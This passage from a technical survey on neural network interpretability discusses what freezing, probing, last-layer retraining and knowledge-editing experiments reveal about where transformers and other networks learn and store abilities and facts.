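| A = 1, B = 2 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
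| A = 1, B = −1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

With the first embeddings, no linear output can do the task, because the unequal pair lies between the two equal ones. With the second, the units sum to 2 for equal tokens and 0 for unequal ones. The frozen weights are the same in both cases, but they do contribute something. If the frozen layer merely passed on s, no embeddings would work, because the value of s for A and B is always halfway between the values for the two equal pairs.

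The trained random transformers behaved much as this account predicts. On modular addition, their number embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%, so the computation used few directions but was spread over many neurons. In a fully trained network, ten directions accounted for 42%. On retrieval, the random transformers developed attention patterns like those of induction heads, but their activations were less concentrated than the fully trained network's. After the first layer, ten directions accounted for 30% of the variation, compared with 84% in the fully trained network.

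At width 16, a random network has far fewer directions that training can use than a wider one. The effect is clearest in modular addition, where full training reached 97.2% and training only the embeddings and output matrix reached 1.3%. Sixteen dimensions are enough for the task, but random layers that narrow don't happen to contain the calculation. Retrieval is less informative about freezing, because even the fully trained network scored only 12.0% at this width.

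Zhong and Andreas also measured how complex a computation the random layers could perform. They trained the embeddings and output matrix of a random transformer of width 512 to imitate the outputs of smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained one of width 32.

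### Was the ability there before training?

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before training, and that suitable inputs give access to them. A good argument for this is that each embedding represents one number, so no embedding can store the answer for a pair. The frozen layers have to combine the two numbers, and they do so correctly for pairs outside the training data.

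On the other interpretation, the embeddings supplied the ability. Before training, nothing in the network connects the token for 17 with the number 17. In the retrieval task, the token that requests a marker differs from the marker, so an untrained network cannot match the request to the right earlier marker. Training supplied these connections, and 10,000 batches of 1,000 sequences gave it plenty of opportunity to do so.

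A theoretical result strengthens the second reading. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a *soft prompt*, a series of vectors placed before the input. They prove that with the right soft prompt, a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition. They construct the prompt from sample points x₁, …, xₙ of the function and their values y₁, …, yₙ, choosing the vectors so that the network's output is close to

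estimate at x = sum of k(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / sum of k(x, xᵢ)

where k is larger the closer xᵢ is to x. The frozen layer does the averaging, but all the information about the function comes from the prompt. If this counted as an ability that the network already had, every such network would have the ability to compute every such function, and the claim would tell us nothing about any particular network.

The random layers seem to supply general operations, such as comparing and mixing vectors, that the embeddings turn into a solution to the task. The freezing result still shows that the attention and MLP weights did not need training, but this doesn't mean the untrained network could already add.

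### Retraining the last layer

The question matters more in practice for trained networks that rely on a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. A network trained on these images does badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It may have learned only about backgrounds, or it may have learned about birds as well but still base its answers on the background.

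Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They discarded the trained network's output layer, froze everything below it and fitted a new linear output layer on a separate set of images, with equal numbers from each combination of bird and background. They call this method deep feature reweighting.

Suppose the frozen layers provide a bird signal b and a background signal g, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the original output is 0.4b + 0.6g. The output has the correct sign whenever b and g agree. For a waterbird on land, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the network predicts "landbird". A new output layer trained on balanced data learns to rely on b, because g no longer predicts the label. This works only if the frozen layers provide b in a form that a linear layer can use, so a recovery in accuracy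 suggests that the network had learned the right feature but gave it too little weight.

The researchers repeated the experiment on three other datasets. In CelebA, the network recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the misleading cue. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the cue. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the cue. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and cue on which the network is least accurate. For the last two columns, the researchers removed the smallest groups, where the cue misleads, before training the original network.

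| Dataset | Original network | New output layer | Original, trained without exceptions | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

In another Waterbirds experiment, which involved no retraining, a network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its output for a whole image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much like 0.4b + 0.6g.

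The bird features were certainly there, but it is less clear where they came from, because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted an output layer to the ImageNet network without first training the network on Waterbirds, it scored 88.7% on the worst group. Without pretraining, the whole procedure reached only 53.9%. Training on Waterbirds thus added little to the bird features, and the recovery mostly shows that the training didn't destroy them.

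The CelebA results are better evidence that training with a misleading cue can teach a network the right feature. ImageNet features alone scored 73.1% on CelebA, while a network trained on CelebA from random weights scored 39.8% before its output layer was replaced and 85.0% after.

### Objections to the underweighting account

A network doesn't always learn the right feature alongside the misleading one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. They proved that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the real rule if there were no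 shortcut.

The cause resembles the competition between fast and slow components described earlier. With the usual loss for two classes, an example that the network classifies correctly by a margin m affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This is 0.5 at m = 0 but 0.018 at m = 4, about 28 times less. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, they contribute little to learning, and the real rule barely develops. LaBonte and Muthukumar also report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule if exceptions make up a constant share of the data. Both features then remain, in separate groups of hidden units.

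Retraining the output layer can also fail when the network has learned the feature. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that a new output layer helps even if its training data are as unbalanced as the original data. They varied the ratio of exceptions to ordinary examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. The new layer improved results significantly only when its training data were better balanced than the original network's. Retraining on unbalanced data is therefore a poor test of whether a feature is missing, because the cue still predicts most of the labels and the new layer can rely on it as the old one did.

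Hill and colleagues also found that a new output layer performed much like an entire network trained at the same ratio. This supports the underweighting account for these benchmarks, since the features learned from unbalanced data were nearly as useful as those learned from balanced data. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), using last-layer retraining to compare training methods. Features from ordinary training were about as good as those from methods designed to resist misleading cues, while architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

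The penalty on large weights, which made Emneby and colleagues' probes better for intervening, can also bias the linear layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that it can favour a misleading feature over the right one if the activations vary more along the misleading one. Suppose the misleading feature has a standard deviation of 5 and the right one a standard deviation of 1. To change the score by 1 for a typical example, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the misleading feature but 1 on the right one. The penalty depends on the squared weights, 0.04 and 1, so it is 25 times as large for the right feature.

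Holstege and colleagues address this by *whitening* the activations, which rescales them so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a misleading feature that matched 90% of the training labels, an ordinary probe relied heavily on that feature. A probe trained on the whitened data was almost perfect, as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. A low score after retraining may therefore come from the probe rather than the network. But whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise, whose influence the regularization penalty would otherwise have limited. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting their estimate of how much each direction varies.

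The right feature may also be readable in an earlier layer but no longer in the last one. *Deep feature reweighting* misses it in that case. This is a reason to fit the linear layer to features from all layers, as *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) proposes.

### Reused or relearned features

A similar question arises in *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a popular method, uses two loops. For each task, the inner loop takes a few gradient steps from a shared set of starting weights. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to improve the results of those steps. The starting weights may work well because they are easy to adapt to produce new features for each task, or because they already produce features that suit most tasks.

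Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tried to decide between these explanations by freezing layers while the network adapted to a new task. Their network had four convolutional layers and an output layer. Each test task had five kinds of object the network had never seen, with one or five labelled photographs of each. The output layer has to change because its first unit may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next, so the question is about the four layers below it.

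| Procedure | One photograph per class | Five photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt every layer (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Adapt only the output layer in the test | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Adapt only the output layer in training and in the test | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No adaptation; compare features directly | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| The same comparison in an untrained network | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Freezing all four convolutional layers during the test lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one photograph and 2.1 with five. The activations of these layers hardly changed during adaptation, with similarity scores above 0.9, while those of the output layer scored below 0.5. The same pattern appeared after only a third of the training. The researchers conclude that the network mostly reuses its features.

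The fourth row of the table is the most convincing because no part of the network is trained during the test. The researchers removed the output layer and compared each new photograph's features with those of the labelled photographs. The more similar a labelled photograph was, the more its label counted toward the answer. This did as well as full adaptation, so gradient steps during the test can't have produced the ability.

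Guessing would score 20%, so the untrained network in the last row accounts for 12.9 of the 28 points above chance with one photograph, and for 23.2 of the 42.2 points with five. About half of the performance above chance therefore needs no learned features. The untrained network also did better than one that Raghu and colleagues trained on all the tasks together, with no adaptation and no separate output layer for each task. That trained network scored only 26.5% and 34.2% in the same comparison.

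The finding applies to new classes from a familiar dataset. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points out that BOIL, which adapts the lower layers instead of the output layer, outperforms MAML when the test tasks come from a different dataset, so features that need no change for similar tasks may well need to change for others.

### When a test can teach

All these experiments except the feature comparison and the grey backgrounds involve training during the test, and this training may teach the ability the test was meant to detect. Several controls help, but each rules out something different.

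An untrained network can be too easy a baseline to beat, because a trained network may have learned generally useful features without learning the one in question. Kirichenko and colleagues used a stricter baseline for images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify. The label depended on the bottom half, but in some training sets the top half always matched the label, and a network trained on those sets relied entirely on the top half.

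The researchers froze such a network and fitted a new output layer to balanced images. They did the same with a comparison network trained only on the top halves. When the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, the first network scored 99% on its worst group and the comparison network scored 92.5%, so the first network had learned something about the bottom half. When the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, the comparison network scored 92.1% and the first network did about the same, so the first network's high score is not evidence that it had learned anything about clothes. When the training data contained even a few exceptions, the first network did better than the comparison network on every kind of image.

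The number of training examples also matters, because a small amount of data should be enough to bring out an ability that is already there and merely underweighted. The new output layer for Waterbirds needed only about 500 images. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the same small balanced dataset, accuracy on the worst group was 35.6%, so those images alone could not have taught the network to recognise the birds. The random transformers, by contrast, had 10 million training sequences for retrieval. Description length, which Voita and Titov used for probes, is a more systematic measure of the effort needed to extract an ability.

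With only 500 images and 2,048 features per image, however, a linear layer can fit almost any set of labels. The test therefore needs held-out cases, which should require the ability itself. The held-out number pairs showed that the output matrix had only memorised sums, just as control tasks with random labels show how much a probe can memorise. But held-out cases don't show when a network learned a general rule. The random transformers also got every held-out pair right once their embeddings were trained, and they may have learned the rule during that training.

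Tests that train nothing give the safest evidence, but they can mislead too, because removing a misleading cue may leave another in its place. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that a network may mistake a blank top half for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. The network would then still be using the top of the image to answer.

Combining a probe with a freezing experiment rules out more explanations, but several remain for every combination of results. In the table, the probe is applied to a component's activations after ordinary training, and the component is frozen at its random initial weights in a separate training run.

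| | Freezing is harmless | Freezing is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| High probe score | The component learned the property, but others can take over; its random weights already passed the property on; or the task doesn't require the property | The component learned the property and others can't replace it; or the network doesn't use the property, and freezing did harm for another reason, such as random weights that garble the signal |
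| Low probe score | The component contributes little; its inputs can adapt to its random weights, as in random transformers; or training failed even with nothing frozen, as with the attention that labels did not teach | The component encodes the property in a form or place that the probe missed; it does a different but necessary job, such as directing attention; or it isn't needed, and its random weights do harm |

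## Where is knowledge stored?

A question about where a language model stores a fact can be about its activations or its weights. For example, a probe may be able to read the Eiffel Tower's location, Paris, from the activations at a particular layer and token. But the model computes its activations afresh for every input, so some of its weights must hold the fact. Some weights may also be easier than others to retrain so that the model answers "Rome" instead. Probing finds where a fact is readable, and training one component while freezing the rest mostly finds where training can change the fact, but neither method directly identifies the weights that hold it.

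The layer that stores a fact can differ from the layers where a probe can read it or an edit can change the model's answer. Suppose a model has two layers and a residual stream of two numbers, the scores for Paris and Rome, which both start at zero. Given a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, layer 1 adds (4, 0) and layer 2 adds nothing, so Paris gets a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%. Layer 1's weights hold the fact, and a probe can read it after either layer. Suppose we then freeze layer 1 and train layer 2 to produce "Rome". If layer 2 learns to add (0, 8), the output is (4, 8) and Rome gets 98%. The edit succeeds even though layer 2 had no part in storing the fact, and layer 1 still holds the original.

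### Facts that a model can recite but a probe can't find

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, using about 50 templates for each kind of sentence, and trained small language models on these biographies alone. They then trained each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had also seen.

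With one biography per person and the facts always in the same order, the model learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each upcoming fact with over 99% accuracy as it processed the text. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and a larger model with more training had the same problem. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

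To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the last layer's activations at the token just before each fact. Each classifier had to predict one of the six facts, sometimes one that came much later in the biography. The table gives the accuracy of predicting the employer from the earliest of these tokens, which comes after the person's name but before any of the facts.

| Biographies per person | Sentence order | Employer readable at the first tested token | Questions answered correctly |
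|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed | 2% | 9.7% |
| One | Shuffled | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five, same wording | Shuffled | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five, varied wording | Fixed | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five, varied wording | Shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

In the first row, the probe was about as accurate as always guessing the most common employer. Its accuracy stayed that low until the token right before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model's weights therefore stored the employer, but its activations encoded it only after the model had read the rest of the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding facts, such as the birth date and university. This knowledge didn't help the model answer questions, which supply only the person's name.

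Most of the 21.4% probe score in the second row comes from the roughly one in six shuffled biographies where the employer comes first, because the probe is then reading the token right before it. This is why the row looks like an exception, with a better probe score but fewer correct answers. The question scores are also averages over all six facts, so 41% can occur alongside a score of 5.5% for the employer.

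These probes weren't strictly linear, because Allen-Zhu and Li, like Griffiths and Musolesi, also let the token embeddings change, though only by a low-rank update with about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The update alone can't explain the high scores, because the same procedure found almost nothing in the first row. Making the probe more powerful by also adjusting the query and value weights didn't significantly improve the low scores. In a further test, the model received only a person's name, and the probes' accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions.

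Whether a fact is readable at a person's name can even depend on text about other people. When the researchers added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had only one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned from the added biographies to connect facts with names in general. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same dataset, also treats varied wording as crucial for learning facts in a usable form.

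### Facts that a probe can find but the model doesn't state

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, looked for knowledge that is present in a model's activations but missing from its answers. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, so they could check what each model had seen. For the rarest entities, which appeared exactly once in the data, the model with 7 billion weights chose the right answer from four options 54% of the time, while a linear probe scored 84%.

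These two figures are not comparable. The probe received a question and one answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Its score is the average estimate for correct answers only, so a probe that assigned every answer a probability of 100% would score 100%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have different scales, and mainly compare how the test conditions rank on each measure.

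Another classifier in the same study gives a fairer comparison. It rated all four answers from the activations and chose the highest-rated one, so guessing would score 25% for both the classifier and the model.

| Weights in the model | Rare entities: model | Rare entities: classifier | Common entities: model | Common entities: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
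| 13 billion | 60.9% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 79.4% | 92.2% | 93.0% |

The gap for rare entities falls from 22 points to 11 as the models grow, which supports the paper's claim that larger models express more of what they encode. There is little gap for common entities.

Some of the 22 points may have nothing to do with hidden knowledge. The model's score is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random from its output probabilities, while the classifier always chose its top-rated answer. The classifier also did surprisingly well on questions about events after the models' release. For the smallest model, the classifier chose the right answer 53% of the time on one set of these questions and 35% on another. The model can't have stored these facts, so the classifier was probably using other clues, such as how plausible each answer sounded.

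### How many bits can the trainable weights hold?

Freezing can provide some evidence about which weights hold knowledge. Weights frozen at random values contain nothing from the training data, so anything the network memorises must be in the weights that were trained.

Dong and colleagues used a task with 512², or 262,144, keys, each paired with a random number from 1 to 512. No rule connects keys with values, so the network has to store every answer. Specifying one of 512 equally likely values takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the whole list takes 9 × 262,144, or about 2.36 million bits. The researchers calculated

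bits per trainable weight = total bits × training accuracy / number of trainable weights

| Model | Training accuracy | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

(The paper's running text swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the accuracies and weight counts confirm the ones given here.)

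Dividing by the number of trainable weights makes the comparison fairer, since freezing the MLPs leaves only half of the weights trainable. If each trainable weight had stored as much as a weight in the standard model, Frozen-MLP would have reached 50% accuracy instead of 19%. The standard model's 2.98 bits is also a lower bound, because the model had learned every pair and might have stored more if it had been trained on more pairs.

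Dong and colleagues conclude that the MLPs are largely responsible for memorisation but that attention contributes too. Their results also show why the drop in memorisation from freezing a component doesn't measure what the component stores. Freezing the MLPs reduced memorisation by 1.91 million bits, or 4.8 bits for each of the 395,520 frozen weights. Freezing the query and key weights reduced it by 0.73 million bits, or 11 bits for each of the 66,048 frozen weights. These weights are unlikely to have held 11 bits each when the network averaged three bits per weight. Training them probably allowed other weights to store more, for example by giving the MLPs inputs that were easier to tell apart.

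Zhong and Andreas tested how well random transformers, in which only the embeddings and the output matrix are trained, can memorise key-value pairs. Their two-layer network stored 0.41 bits per trainable weight and recalled 4.5% of the pairs, compared with 2.88 bits and 80.5% when all the weights were trained. A wider random transformer had learned modular addition perfectly, but that task has a rule that the frozen layers can help to compute. In the memorisation task, each key consists of two numbers, and each number's embedding has to work for hundreds of unrelated pairs.

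These experiments measure how much the remaining weights can store when the others are frozen. The same weights may store much less when the whole network is trained, because they don't have to compensate for frozen ones.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

An obvious way to correct a single fact in a trained model is to find the layer that stores the fact and edit that layer's weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this plan in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

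To locate facts they used *causal tracing*, which works as follows.

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.923 in one of their examples.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, replace the MLP outputs with those from the clean run.
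4. Calculate the share of the lost probability that returns:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy)

If restoring the outputs raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. The researchers used groups of five layers and took the largest effect at any token as each layer's result.

They then edited each fact at one layer at a time to make GPT-J give a false answer. One method, ROME, calculates a small change to a single MLP matrix. Another trains one layer's MLP with ordinary gradient descent, limiting how far each weight can move and freezing everything else. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

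The sample was 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For ROME at layer 6, its default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored in that layer were slightly harder to edit there. In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both.

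| Edit method | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Gradient training of one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |

The ROME result is less striking than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Gradient training is a better test because the choice of layer left about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Tracing explained 6.2% of the variation on its own, but added only 0.2 percentage points once the layer was known. It therefore mostly predicted which layers are easy to edit in general, and hardly anything about individual facts.

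Hase and colleagues tried several ways to find a stronger link between tracing results and edit success. They erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them, and they repeated the analysis for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer on a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, it explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variance in edit success than the layer alone.

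They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, as in the two-layer example. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proposes, more specifically, that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited weights held the fact. Its evidence is that patching activations along one direction has about the same effect as a ROME-style change to the weights.

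### What do successful edits show?

If edits can succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component stored anything. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's activations by the average difference between its activations for true and false answers. This made the model more truthful, but the same procedure at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

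This is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it seems, because the selection and the intervention both relied on the same activations, so a head with a poor probe would also have received a poor intervention. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, with everything else frozen. The edits at random heads were now often as good as those at the selected heads, and about as good as an edit that could use every head. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five matched the edit that could use every head, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

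The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model assigned probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing new ones, so they may have some connection with truthfulness in the original model. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but it shows that a trained edit can create a behaviour in a place where a probe finds little trace of it.

The link between tracing and editing may also look weak because tracing a fact to a single layer is unreliable, and noisy measurements can hide a real relationship. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" from three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and found it at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

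Some newer studies report that tracing does help identify where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects.

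The correlations in the diffusion models compare layers, not individual facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues. Suppose layer 5 has an average tracing effect of 0.6 and an edit success rate of 95%, while layer 20 has an average effect of 0.2 and a success rate of 70%. Tracing then correctly identifies the better layer to edit. But if facts with effects of 0.9 and 0.3 at layer 5 are equally easy to edit there, tracing each fact separately adds nothing.

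How useful tracing appears also depends on what it is compared with. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better than editing the last three layers on most measures, with 95.2% of edits succeeding against 94.8%. But the last layers are a weak alternative, since ROME did worst on GPT-J's last layer. A stronger test would compare tracing with the best fixed choice of layers.

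### Teaching new skills to part of a model

One way to look for the parts of a network that learn a new task is to train the whole network and measure what changes. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on chest X-rays, the similarity between its activations before and after was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last group of layers, where 1 means identical up to rotation and overall scale. But a later layer's activations also change because its inputs do, so low similarity doesn't show that the layer itself had to change.

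Training one component at a time directly tests where a network stores knowledge. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. They taught it five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and telling the time from clocks. They kept the other components at their pretrained values. The table shows the average gain on each skill right after training on it, and the change on eight general tests after training on all five, both in percentage points.

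| What trains | Gain on new skills | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Query, key and value weights only | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| MLPs | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLPs without their last matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Training only the attention layers produced 78% of the gain from training the whole language model, and training only the MLPs produced 98%. Either component can therefore learn most of what is needed while the other stays fixed. The shares don't describe how the whole model divides the learning between its components, because they add up to far more than 100%. The results also don't show that attention could store new facts as well as the MLPs can, because skills such as counting follow general rules, unlike the 262,144 random pairs.

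The last row is the most informative about what training disturbs. Each MLP in this model has two matrices that detect patterns in the input and a third that writes the result into the residual stream. Freezing only the third matrix barely reduced learning but avoided most of the damage to other abilities. The three matrices are usually the same size, so this froze about a third of the MLP weights. A fair control would freeze a random third.

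The best place to train also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, training the vision encoder and its connection to the language model raised scores by 12.1 points, not far below the 16.8 points from training the whole language model. In LLaVA-NeXT, the same training raised scores by only 0.1 points. Attention training also did more harm in LLaVA-NeXT, where it lowered scores on the general tests by 7.7 points.

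A model can also score lower on the general tests while its weights still hold the knowledge. After MLP training on counting, the model tended to caption ordinary photographs by counting things in them, as in "There are 2 photos in the photo". Zhu and colleagues found that the model's likelihood of producing number words in captions correlated strongly (0.84) with the drop in general test scores. Some of the lost performance also returned when the model learned the next skill, without any practice on the old tasks, so the weights must still have held much of what the model seemed to have forgotten.
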